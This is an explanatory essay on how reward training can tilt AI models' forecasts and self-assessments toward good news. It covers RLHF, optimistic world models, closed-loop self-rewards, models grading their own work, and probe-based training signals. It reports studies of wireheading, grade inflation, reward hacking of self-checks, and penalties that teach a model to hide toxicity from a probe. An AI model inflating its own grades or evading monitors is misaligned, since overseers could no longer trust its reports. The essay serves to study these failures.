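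A one-point lead means that raters prefer the reassuring answer 73% of the time, or with odds of about 2.7 to 1. At β = 1, training multiplies the chatbot's own odds of giving that answer by the same number, treating the raters' preference as if it were evidence. The 2022 paper and the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) both describe training this way, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

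Whether this update improves accuracy depends on where the reward comes from. If a program checks each answer against the facts, the reward is evidence, and the formula shifts probability towards correct answers. If a rater prefers to hear that bridges are sound, the reward provides no information about the crack, but the formula still shifts probability towards the answers the rater prefers. The formula also describes only how often the model gives each answer. Researchers would have to measure the model's internal estimate of the damage to find out whether it changes too.

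### Conditioning on success

A tilt can also come from planning, without any bonus for optimistic forecasts. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews a family of methods that turn the choice of an action into a problem of inference. The planner adds an imaginary observation to each step, meaning "this step was optimal", and gives it the probability e^{r}, where r is the reward for that step and is never positive. It then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions must have led there. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a whole trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, becomes

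$$p(\tau\mid\text{success})\propto p(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

This is the exponential form again, with entire futures as the outcomes. If every action has only one possible result, the formula changes only what the agent will do, which is the purpose of planning. If chance affects the result, the formula also changes what the agent believes the world will do in response.

Consider a truck driver who can take a detour at a cost of 1 or cross a cracked bridge. Crossing costs nothing if the bridge holds, which has a 70% chance, and 10 if it fails. The expected value of crossing is −3, so the detour is better. But Levine shows that conditioning on success replaces the average over next states with

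$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]$$

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. For the bridge this gives log(0.7 + 0.3e^{−10}), or about −0.36, and crossing now looks better than the detour. Given success, the believed chance of failure falls from 30% to about 0.002%. A planner that starts with no preference between the routes would cross about 66% of the time.

Levine explains that the method implicitly lets the agent influence chance events, with a penalty that depends on how far they depart from the true dynamics. An agent with that freedom would remove the rare disasters first. The fix is to hold the transition probabilities at the model's values and vary only the choice of actions. The log of the average exponential then becomes an ordinary average, and the bridge's value returns to −3. The driver would cross about 12% of the time because the method still keeps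 some randomness in its choices, but would no longer believe that the bridge is safe.

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, faces the same problem because it represents preferences as a probability distribution over what the agent will observe. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues show that when beliefs about states and actions can vary together, a plan can rely on favourable states that its actions cannot bring about. They combine active inference with an existing correction that penalises uncertainty about which action the plan takes, so that the policy performs as well as the plan predicts. In three small grid worlds, the full method did better than versions without this correction or without the terms that encourage information gathering.

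*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) identifies which approximations cause the tilt. Exact inference over long futures often takes too much computation, so planners restrict their beliefs to a simpler family. A structured family, as in Levine's fix, keeps the model's predicted transitions and leaves only the actions free, and its forecasts don't tilt. A mean-field family treats the unknown transition probabilities and the path of future states as independent. Without the structured constraint, the best transitions in this family lean towards high-value states.

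The mean-field family also averages differently. Suppose an agent considers 10% and 50% equally plausible as the chance of a good outcome. The structured family predicts the ordinary average, 30%. The mean-field family uses a geometric mean, which comes to 25% after rescaling. An extra value of 1 for the good outcome then raises the prediction to about 48%. A developer might choose this approximation for convenience, without intending to make the agent optimistic.

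### World models that are optimistic by design

Other researchers accept a tilted model and try to limit its effects. The reward-weighted world model in *Mismatched No More* is the exponential form with the logarithm of the reward as the utility. In the earlier example, the outcomes with rewards of 1 and 9 had true probabilities of 90% and 10%, and both became 50%. This weighting raises the average reward from 1.8 to 5.

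To prevent the policy from relying on that inflated number, the method trains it on an adjusted reward. For a single step, this is

$$\tilde r=\log R+\log\frac{p}{q}$$

where R is the original reward, p is the true probability of the outcome and q is the model's. The second term subtracts from the reward wherever the model predicts an outcome too often. In the example, both outcomes have an adjusted reward of about 0.588, and e^{0.588} is 1.8, the true average. For longer sequences, the paper proves that the adjusted objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true expected return, whatever the model and policy. An earlier method, VMBPO, omits the logarithm of the reward and maximises an upper bound instead. It can prefer a policy with a slightly lower return if that return varies much more.

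Mete and colleagues have a different reason to want optimism, which is that an agent learning from its own actions can get stuck. Suppose a few unlucky trips convince a driver that the faster of two roads is slow. The driver stops using it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Too much optimism about a road doesn't trap the driver in this way. Kumar and Becker proposed a remedy for this imbalance in 1982, reward-biased estimation, which chooses the model

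$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\Big\{\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln p(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)+\alpha\,\max_\pi J(p,\pi)\Big\}$$

Here t is the number of observations, and in observation i, action aᵢ in state sᵢ led to state s′ᵢ. J(p, π) is the total reward that policy π would earn if model p were correct. The first term is the average log score. The second term, weighted by α, is a bonus for good news. It is the linear bonus from the bridge example, applied to an entire model.

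The formula also shows why data about an action should weaken the tilt. In a simple one-step model, each action has its own probabilities and a good outcome is worth 1. If n of the t observations involve the action that looks best, they make up n/t of the average log score, so the effective bonus for that action is k = αt/n. With α = 0.0001 and 100,000 observations, an action that the agent has tried ten times has k = 1, and a predicted 20% chance of success rises to 45%. If the agent has tried the action 1,000 times instead, k is 0.01 and the prediction rises only to 20.2%.

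The theory requires α to shrink towards zero while αt grows without limit. The first condition removes the bias from predictions about actions the agent keeps trying, and the second ensures that the agent eventually returns to actions it has neglected. Mete and colleagues kept α constant at 0.0001 in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't cover those results. They leave the convergence of their gradient-based version to future work. In their sensitivity tests, setting α to 0.1 sharply reduced performance.

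Their headline result also depends heavily on two of the 26 Atari games, Krull and Up N Down, which account for about 97% of the rise in the mean score. Average scores rose in 14 games and fell in 11. In Krull the average doubled, but the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few very high-scoring runs must explain the increase. When the researchers added optimism to a second world model, STORM, its mean score rose only from 76% to 81% of the human reference.

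The evidence is stronger for tasks with rare rewards, where exploration should matter most. In the game Private Eye, the average score rose from 894 to 1,676, and the optimistic agent still scored nearly twice as much after 40 million samples. It also learned faster in versions of two simulated balancing tasks that give reward only near the goal.

An agent can also explore without distorting its forecasts. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) fix the transition probabilities to those of the learned model, because letting them vary would make the agent optimistic. Their agent explores by favouring actions that should provide the most information about its model. By its tenth episode, it kept a pendulum upright 75% of the time and a pole on a cart upright 89% of the time, more than any method they compared it with. Without the terms that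 favour informative actions, it failed to reach the goal in the tenth episode on three of the four tasks.

Kandemir and Çelikok warn that an agent that explores by information gain alone can give up on the best action too soon. The information gained from an action shrinks in proportion to the number of times the agent has tried it, but the error in the action's estimated value shrinks only with the square root of that number. They correct this by using the square root of the information gain, which still does not change the transition probabilities.

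### When experience can't correct the tilt

The case for deliberate optimism depends on two safeguards. Real experience should correct an agent that expects too much, and an adjusted reward can keep the agent's estimate of success valid even while its model is biased toward good outcomes. Both require data that include bad outcomes.

The adjusted reward requires the true probability p, which is unknown, so *Mismatched No More* trains a classifier to tell real events from those the model generates. The classifier's output is used to estimate p/q, and the lower bound holds only if the classifier is optimal. Suppose the real data happen to contain only the outcome worth 9. A classifier trained on them would treat that outcome as certain, and the joint objective would settle on a model that always predicts it. The estimated return would be 9, five times the true average. The log score has the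 same weakness, because it can't penalise a model for missing an outcome that never appears in the data.

Data on bad outcomes is often the hardest to collect. A city can't let bridges collapse to improve its forecasts, and a cautious agent avoids situations in which it might fail. People who record training examples may also keep mainly the successful ones. This has the same effect as conditioning on success. If a data set includes every success but only one failure in ten, the odds of success in the data are ten times the true odds, and a model that fits the data perfectly will predict a 71% chance of success when the true chance is 20%.

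World models for robots provide evidence of this, since much of their training data shows tasks going well. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of such models, the real robot fails to lift a milk carton. The world model Wan2.2 generates a video of a clean lift, even though its instruction describes a failed attempt. The paper attributes this to training on mostly successful attempts. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared success rates in world models with those in a simulator for versions of a robot policy from different points in its training. Two of the world models systematically overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, which made good and bad policies look more alike. These errors support the argument about missing failures, but they can be explained without a utility term, so they aren't evidence that reward training tilted the models.

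Adding failures to the training data helps, but a model can become less optimistic without becoming more accurate. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training on fresh failures reduced optimism by 12.4 percentage points but also lowered the predicted value of actions that succeed. The researchers also tried labelling every altered replay as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. This reduced optimism too, but the gap in predicted value between successes and failures was only 0.103, compared with 0.282 for their own method. A test for tilt therefore has to check the model's predictions for successes and failures separately.

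The safeguards also offer little protection to people who rely on a world model's predictions of what will happen. Researchers increasingly use these models to evaluate robot policies before running them. In a test in *DreamTrue* (2026), a line fitted to the baseline models' predictions gives a predicted success rate of about 27% for a policy that actually succeeds 20% of the time, and about 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. The paper's own model, trained further to follow the robot's actions more faithfully, reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

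A world model can predict a policy's success rate correctly and still be wrong about how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and checked the stage of a task at which each policy failed. For all seven, the pattern of failures across policies agreed only weakly with the reference environment. An engineer who used these models to decide which part of a policy to repair could easily choose the wrong part.

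An agent trained with *Mismatched No More* has the adjusted reward to compensate for its optimistic model, but someone who asks the model for a forecast gets only the tilted probability. In the example with rewards of 1 and 9, the model would give the better outcome a 50% chance, when the true chance is 10%. A gambler who played the same game every day would soon notice the difference, but a city that closes a bridge because of a forecast may never learn whether the forecast was right.

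## When a system is rewarded for its own reading of the world

Suppose a city pays a bridge inspector whenever a bridge turns out to be sound. The payment depends on the bridge, so it doesn't change the inspector's best forecast. Now suppose the city never finds out which bridges stood, and instead pays whenever the inspector reads a bridge as sound. If that payment also trains how the inspector sees bridges, the result is a closed loop, meaning that the value signal used in training comes from a reading that the same signal can change.

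If the payment equals q, the probability of soundness that the inspector reads from the photograph, then a higher q always earns more, whatever the photograph shows. With no other training signal, the inspector maximizes the payment by reading 100% for every bridge. Adding the log score would pull q back towards the true probability, with a strength that depends on the score's weight. If the log score has a tenth of the payment's weight, the reading that maximizes the combined reward for a bridge with a 20% chance of being sound is still 92%.

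Game scores are the standard example of a reward from outside the agent. The emulator, the program that runs the game, adds up the points, so an agent that mistakes a pit for solid ground gains nothing from the mistake.

### Byrnes's argument about wishful thinking

In *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, argued against closed loops, warning that they could teach a brain to see every view as a beautiful ocean scene. He concluded that the brain must train its low-level vision in another way, probably by predicting its next inputs. Prediction also provides more information per example, because the error shows which parts of the picture were wrong and in which direction, while a reward is a single number that doesn't show how to improve.

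In the discussion below the post, Byrnes explained what was wrong with the ocean views example. He thinks people like certain landscapes partly because of the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that runs simple visual tests specified by the genome. Learning doesn't alter those tests, so nobody can get the reward they trigger by learning to see differently. Byrnes has since cautioned that he may not endorse everything in the post.

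His better example is the reward of finding only A+ grades on a school report card. The brainstem can't read English, so the reward has to depend on the cortex, which learned what the letters mean. If a learning rule then adjusted those same parts of the cortex to maximise reward, they would learn to see an A+ whatever grade was on the card.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reward depends on the system's own reading of the situation.
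2. Training can change that reading in whatever way raises the reward.
3. Nothing else holds the reading to the facts.
4. The reading therefore drifts towards good news.

Scott Alexander's essay *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* makes the same argument about bad news. Someone who travels to lion country and meets a lion should learn to avoid such trips. But if the visual cortex also learned from pleasure and pain, it would learn not to recognise lions, because recognising one is unpleasant.

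Alexander also describes a case that protecting perception would not solve. A person who notices a yellowish blob at the edge of their vision has to turn their head to find out whether it is a lion, and reward does train actions like turning the head. He suggests that people who fear they are behind on their taxes avoid opening their accounts for a similar reason. A system with perfectly accurate perception could therefore still form an overly cheerful picture of the world by learning to avoid looking for bad news.

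### Does anything hold the reading to the facts?

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that training a whole network on reward does work. DeepMind's Atari agent learned to see by training on the game score, with much the same methods used to train networks to classify labelled photographs. Byrnes replied that the emulator supplies the score, so the reward doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the game. This narrows the argument, since reward can train perception without causing wishful thinking if it comes from outside the agent.

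In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander collects several versions of another objection, that false beliefs lead to worse outcomes. An unnoticed lion does far more harm than the fright of seeing it, so a learner that maximises total reward should learn to see lions. One commenter argues that an agent needs accurate probabilities to choose the best action, so reward alone could in principle teach the visual cortex to recognise lions. These objections count against the premise that nothing else keeps the reading accurate, and they succeed wherever a real outcome eventually affects the learner.

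Byrnes accepts this for games, where an agent gets many attempts, or episodes. An Atari agent with a delusion falls into the snake pit and dies, then starts again with weights that make the delusion less likely. An animal has only one life, so it can't learn from a fatal mistake. Natural selection could still favour brains in which reward doesn't train perception directly, which is how Byrnes believes brains work. AI developers can restart a system as often as they like, but this doesn't help if failures never affect the reward, and in a closed loop they may not.

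Alexander imagines checking the price of his Bitcoin every day. A green up arrow makes him feel rich and a red down arrow makes him feel poor, but he never sells, so no real outcome confirms what he saw. Yet he doesn't start to hallucinate green arrows, so something other than the final outcome must be protecting his perception. He suggests that reward may be unable to reach his perception. Byrnes's *In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* proposes the same separation for AI. Alexander also suggests that a change large enough to flip the arrow would damage his vision in many other ways.

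### Internal rewards that begin as good approximations

The commenter who raised the Atari agent also argued that a wholly internal reward is not a problem, and that it might even work better than an external one because it can give feedback more often, as long as it reasonably approximates the ideal signal. On this view, the pleasure of an A+ would train the cortex to read report cards more accurately. The commenter accepts that the reward depends on the reading but denies that this must make the reading drift.

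Experiments on language models now provide a direct test. To train a model on mathematics without an answer key, developers can sample several answers to each problem, treat the most common one as correct, and reward the samples that match it. This is a closed loop, because the model's answers determine the reward and the reward changes its later answers.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared majority voting with training on the real answers, using a small model and about 17,000 problems. At first, majority voting did as well or better on three mathematics tests. Later, the model's answers became more consistent while its accuracy fell. Tuning four settings, including the KL penalty, nearly always affected only the timing of the decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

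They explain the pattern with the exponential form, applied repeatedly. If p is the share of samples that give the majority answer, and training reaches the optimum in one round, the new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

With β = 1, the majority answer's share rises from 60% to 80%. If each later round measures its KL penalty from the latest model, the share rises to 92% and then to 97%. Real training takes smaller steps but moves in the same direction. The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is right. He et al. also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

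The collapse also depends on the number of problems. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more was not. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces this to weights that the problems share. A weight that pushes every answer the same way, such as a general preference for one number, collects reward from all the problems at once, while a weight that affects a single problem collects only that problem's share. In a simplified model with two possible answers and three samples per problem, a shared bias grows while the problems are undecided, with each answer's probability between about 21% and 79%. More problems mean that each one takes longer to settle, which gives the bias more time to grow. Collapse begins at roughly

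$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

problems. Here δ is the size of the random fluctuation that starts the bias, λ is how strongly the shared weight moves each answer, and G is larger for models that begin less confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. Beyond it, the model gives the same answer to every problem, so it agrees with itself perfectly and is right only when that answer happens to fit.

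Ding tested the explanation in a small language-model-style network. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This complicates Alexander's suggestion about the Bitcoin arrow. Shared machinery can protect a reading if distorting it would hurt performance on other tasks, but it can also spread a bias if every task rewards the same distortion. Ding's theory also includes a protective effect, in which becoming more certain about one problem helps settle others.

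Other internal rewards fail too. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports runs that rewarded self-certainty, which measures how far a model's predictions for the next word are from treating all words as equally likely. In two small models, self-certainty rose while accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell to zero. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) rewarded models for answers that they themselves judged correct, with their reasoning suppressed. The share of answers passing this check rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of other models, drawn from three model families, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

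Some evidence supports the commenter, however. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that rewarding a model for agreeing with itself improved it as much as rewarding it with an answer key, without passing on the blind spots of a separate judge. He and his colleagues had more lasting success with number puzzles in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target such as 24. They rewarded the model for solutions that passed its own check. The check became less accurate around step 200, as the model learned to exploit it, but then recovered while real performance kept improving. Checking whether an expression equals the target is much easier than finding one that does, so the model's verdicts were more reliable.

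An internal reward can therefore work as long as the system's reading of the world is accurate. But training may make that reading less accurate while the reward continues to rise, so the problem can't be detected from the reward alone. In these experiments, the rewards favoured agreement, confidence or approval, and the models produced more of those. The experiments don't show models drifting towards pleasant beliefs. A reward for reading bridges as sound would push models towards that reading instead.

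### Models that grade their own work

Rewarding a model with the grade it gives itself creates a particularly simple closed loop. Developers already use self-assessments to train models. Constitutional AI, for example, creates training data from a model's criticism of its own answers. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied what happens when the model's own grade is the entire reward. They call the danger wireheading, a term that goes back to experiments on rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The rats stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking natural rewards such as food.

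The paper begins with a proof about an agent that receives its reward for what it observes, although its designers care about the true state of the world. An action focused on the task can change the observation only by changing the world. A wireheading action, written a_w, changes the observation directly, as if the inspector painted over its own camera lens with a picture of a sound bridge. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Africa and Ting assume that a_w is available in every state and always earns an average of 1, while no task action earns more than r_task, a number below 1. For every task action a, it follows that

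$$Q^*(s,a_w)-Q^*(s,a)\;\ge\;1-r_{\text{task}}\;>\;0$$

where Q* is the total discounted reward from taking an action and then acting as well as possible. An agent that manipulates its observations at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), the highest total possible. An agent that works on the task for one step earns at most r_task and then at most γ/(1 − γ). The difference between the totals is at least 1 − r_task. With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.8, for example, manipulation is worth 10 and a single honest step reduces the total to at most 9.8.

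The proof assumes that manipulation is always possible and always yields the maximum reward, so it is hardly surprising that the best policy is to manipulate. The proof also doesn't show that training will reach that policy. Africa and Ting expect wireheading in practice when a model can influence how its reward is measured, can keep doing so from round to round, and gets more reward this way than from honest work for a sustained period.

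A model that sets its own reward meets all of these conditions. It writes an answer, then a grade g between 0 and 1, and receives g as its reward. An excellent answer with an honest grade of 0.9 earns less than nonsense with a grade of 1. The proof therefore predicts inflated grades but not nonsense answers. An excellent answer with a grade of 1 earns as much as nonsense with the same grade, so the reward stops depending on the quality of the answer.

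Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, solved single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

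The training had three versions. In the Control condition, the model only answered, and its reward was the outside score. In the Honest condition, it also graded its answer, but its reward was still the outside score. In the Selfgrade condition, its reward was its own grade. The Honest and Selfgrade models received the same self-grading instructions, so a difference between them should come from the reward, not from self-grading.

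The researchers trained the models with a policy gradient, using a moving average of recent rewards as the baseline. Suppose the average is 0.7 and a model in the Selfgrade condition gives its own summary full marks, for a reward of 1. The advantage is then 0.3, so the update makes that grade more likely. It also makes the summary more likely, even if the summary is poor, because the researchers combined the probabilities of the answer and the grade in one update.

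The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama graded itself for reward, the reward approached 1 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside grading. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. For film reviews, inflation under self-graded reward was only about 0.20. When the reward ignored the grade, inflation on reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative.

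The comparison for summaries supports the main claim, since counting the grade toward the reward added about 0.37 to the inflation. The remaining 0.55 is harder to interpret. A good summary in different words can have a low ROUGE score, so a model that rates it highly is not necessarily overconfident. The Honest condition also gave the model no reason to grade accurately, because the reward depended only on the answer.

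Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worse on ambiguous tasks because honest work offers a less certain reward there, so manipulation becomes attractive sooner. This is plausible and would fit the finding that a utility term biases a forecast most when the evidence is weak. But inflation also can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, a limit Zhou states for the gap between a judge's verdicts and the truth. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20, even if it gives itself full marks every time. Some of the difference between the tasks may therefore reflect how often the models were right.

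Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still solved 75% of the problems. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and good grades as separate sources of reward. In the Selfgrade condition, however, a correct answer earned nothing by itself. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already add single digits and kept this skill through training.

The researchers didn't measure what the models internally represented about their answers, and the grades alone don't reveal it. A model that writes 1.0 under a bad summary might have come to represent the summary as good, which would be the drift in perception that Byrnes described. It might also represent the summary as bad and misreport it, or it might have learned to write 1.0 without assessing the summary. All three would produce the same grades. Researchers could try to distinguish them by training a probe on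 the outside scores before the reward training, then checking whether its readings rise with the grades. They would need to test the probe again afterwards, since the reward training could also change how the model encodes quality.

The Honest condition removed the direct incentive to inflate the grade by decoupling it from the reward. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for models that understand what their grades are for, because a high grade could still affect people's trust, the choice of future training data or the decision to deploy a model. They didn't observe such behaviour in their two models, but they hadn't designed the experiment to detect it. Even if models lack this understanding, a developer who trains ten versions on outside scores and keeps the one that gives itself the highest grades is favouring inflated grades, although no reward depended on them.

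## Using probe readings as a reward or a penalty

A model that is rewarded according to its own grades can earn more by writing higher ones. A probe avoids this problem because it reads the model's activations instead of a grade the model writes. It also takes little compute to run, which makes it attractive as a training signal when checking every answer would be slow or expensive. But training on a probe also attaches rewards or penalties to the model's internal representation of the world, and the effects depend on how that signal reaches the weights.

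### What a probe's accuracy proves

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, give a typical recipe for training a probe. They had a small language model answer 500 toxic online comments, and they averaged the activations in each layer over the words of each answer. A separate classifier then labelled the answers as toxic or not. From these examples, the probe learned a list of weights w and a constant b for the formula

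$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where h is the averaged list of activations, σ is the logistic function and p is the estimated probability that the answer is toxic. The weights w define a direction, and p rises as the activations move along it. Wehner and Fritz trained one probe per layer, kept the layer that worked best, and used 50 further answers to choose the cut-off above which an answer counts as toxic.

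Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as its AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC on new examples shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but not that the old cut-off still works. If training lowers the scores of all toxic answers from 0.9 to 0.4 and those of all other answers from 0.3 to 0.1, the AUROC is still 1, but a monitor with its cut-off at 0.5 won't flag any of the toxic answers.

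A high AUROC also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.98. They then pushed the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model would solve more puzzles, but found no clear improvement. The model solved about 60% with a medium push, compared with 58% without any push and 58% with an equal push in a random direction. Weaker and stronger pushes along the probe's direction did worse than equal pushes in a random direction.

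A probe may also rely on clues in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Removing words that revealed the behaviour, such as an instruction or a passage of reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

Finally, a probe also learns its labeller's mistakes. If the toxicity classifier misses sarcastic insults, the probe will tend to miss them too, and a test that uses the same classifier won't reveal the error.

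### Two routes for the gradient

A developer can add the probe's reading to the loss as a penalty. In the toxicity study, this loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\,p(h)$$

where the first term is the usual loss for predicting text and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The activations h depend on the model's weights θ, so the gradient of the penalty passes through the probe and into the activations:

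$$\nabla_\theta\,p(h)=p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} w$$

The penalty pushes the activations directly against the probe's direction w. Suppose there are only two activations, h = (1, 3), and the probe has w = (2, 0) and b = 0. Its reading p is σ(2), or 0.88. The slope of p is 0.21 for the first activation and zero for the second, so the penalty lowers the first and doesn't change the second. If the first falls to −1, the reading drops to 0.12, even if the model still writes the same text. Any information about toxicity in the second activation remains, but this probe can't detect it.

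The other route is to use the reading as a reward. The model samples a text y in response to a prompt x, the probe gives the text a score R(y), and training follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here the gradient passes only through the probability of the text, not through the probe. Suppose the bridge inspector is equally likely to write "the bridge is fine" and "there is a crack", and an honesty probe scores them 0.2 and 0.9. Subtracting the average of 0.55 leaves −0.35 and +0.35, so training makes the report of the crack more likely. The update contains no information about how to change the activations behind "the bridge is fine" so that the same text would score better.

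Activations can still change as a side effect, because the weights that determine the text also determine the activations. This matters if the probe reads the model in training. The score of a given text then depends on θ as well, and the true slope of the expected reward has a second term,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big]$$

which the policy gradient leaves out. The training therefore doesn't aim to change the reading of a fixed text. But if the activations drift and some texts happen to score better afterwards, later updates will favour those texts, which makes this an indirect version of the closed loop.

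If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the activations for a given text never change, so the second term disappears. The highest-scoring text may still not be the most truthful, because the probe may give higher scores to a particular style or reproduce its labeller's mistakes.

### Both routes in one small study

Wehner and Fritz used the penalty while training their model to imitate 10,000 toxic comments. They wanted models to be able to learn from unfiltered web text without picking up its tone. Ordinary training raised the share of toxic answers from 22% to 38%, while with the penalty it rose to 35%. The test had only 100 prompts, so the difference was three answers. In another experiment, which averaged ten probes, the share was 36% with λ at 1 and 38% with λ at 1,000, so a much stronger penalty didn't help.

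The set-up suggests a reason. During this kind of training, the text comes from the data set, so the model can reduce the penalty only by changing its activations. Because the comments really are toxic, the penalty in effect rewards the model for representing toxic text as harmless. The rest of the loss still trains the model to write such comments.

The readings became slightly less accurate. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942 afterwards, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training. Probes not used in training scored 0.947, compared with 0.957, and new probes trained on the finished model did as well as before. The information about toxicity was still there, and Wehner and Fritz suggest that its direction had shifted a little.

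They also tried a version of the second route. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the probe picked the most and the least toxic. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, then made the less toxic answer more likely relative to the other. Its gradient also passes only through the probabilities of the text. Toxic answers fell from 23% to 14% when the probe chose the pairs, and to 11% when an ordinary text classifier chose them.

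New probes detected toxicity better after training with the probe (AUROC 0.926) than after training with the classifier (0.770). Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer answers with a low probe reading encourages a model to keep the features that the probe reads. The result is encouraging, but they ran each version only once and describe their measurements as noisy. They also can't tell whether the model had lost its toxic tendencies or only stopped showing them in its answers.

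### Goodfire's reward for correcting false claims

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire ran a much larger experiment using probe scores to reduce false claims. They had Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, write four long answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, then found about five million checkable claims in the answers and checked each one twice. It judged about 23% of the claims to be false or unsupported.

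The researchers used these labels to build a four-step pipeline:

1. A localisation probe marks the words that make up each claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the chance that the claim is false, and flags it if the estimate is at least 70%.
3. Gemma considers the flagged claim in a separate context and writes a reply that keeps, retracts or corrects it.
4. One of two reward probes, for retractions or for corrections, estimates the chance that the reply deals with the error properly.

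Correcting a false claim is much harder than retracting it. Before the reward training, Gemini accepted 69% of Gemma's retractions but only 15% of its corrections. To stop the model from retracting everything, the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65, while corrections could earn up to 0.95. They also adjusted the reward during training to keep retractions at around 40% of replies. A frozen copy of Gemma checked each reply, and vague replies earned nothing while unreadable ones lost 0.2. The training also included a KL penalty.

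The reward probes read the frozen copy's activations throughout the 360 training steps. Scoring replies this way cost about $3,800 for the first 300 steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for checking them with Gemini and web search.

On the test questions, the original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer. The headline reduction of 58% has three parts:

- **Policy effect (10%).** After training, the model made about 15.8 false claims per answer without any help from the probes.
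- **In-context effect (35%).** The number fell to about 9.6 when the system inserted the model's retractions and corrections into the answer as it was being written. An early correction prevents later claims that would have built on the mistake, and it may also make the model more cautious.
- **Direct effect (13%).** The retractions and corrections resolved a further 2.2 false claims per answer, after subtracting the true claims that they wrongly withdrew or changed. This left about 7.4.

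Much of this improvement came from the monitoring. When the researchers gave an untrained Gemma the same probes and inserted its replies in the same way, false claims fell by 31%. In their summary, Prasad and colleagues report that about 25 points of this came from the in-context effect. Training therefore added about 27 points to the total. Part of this gain seems to depend on using a reward. A model that learned to imitate the labelled replies reduced false claims by 39% in total, but without the probes to interrupt it, it made as many false claims as before.

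The probes were also better than Gemma's own written grades for selecting replies. The researchers sampled 256 replies from the untrained model for each flagged claim. Choosing among them with the probes resolved about 34% of the false claims, while choosing by the written grades resolved about 22%. In an earlier version of the project, they used the written grades as the reward, and the model came to make more false claims. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes that its written grades did not.

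The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it didn't achieve its result by saying less. However, it learned to withdraw or alter true claims when questioned, because training rewarded retractions and corrections but never rewarded keeping a claim. The monitor mistakenly flagged about one true claim per answer. The untrained model defended these claims between 29% and 44% of the time, depending on the run, while the trained model defended them at most 0.1% of the time.

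In about 3% of answers, the corrections disrupted the text. In one, about the real Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model began by discussing the case, then wrote that it knew of no such case, and kept alternating between discussing it and retracting what it had written.

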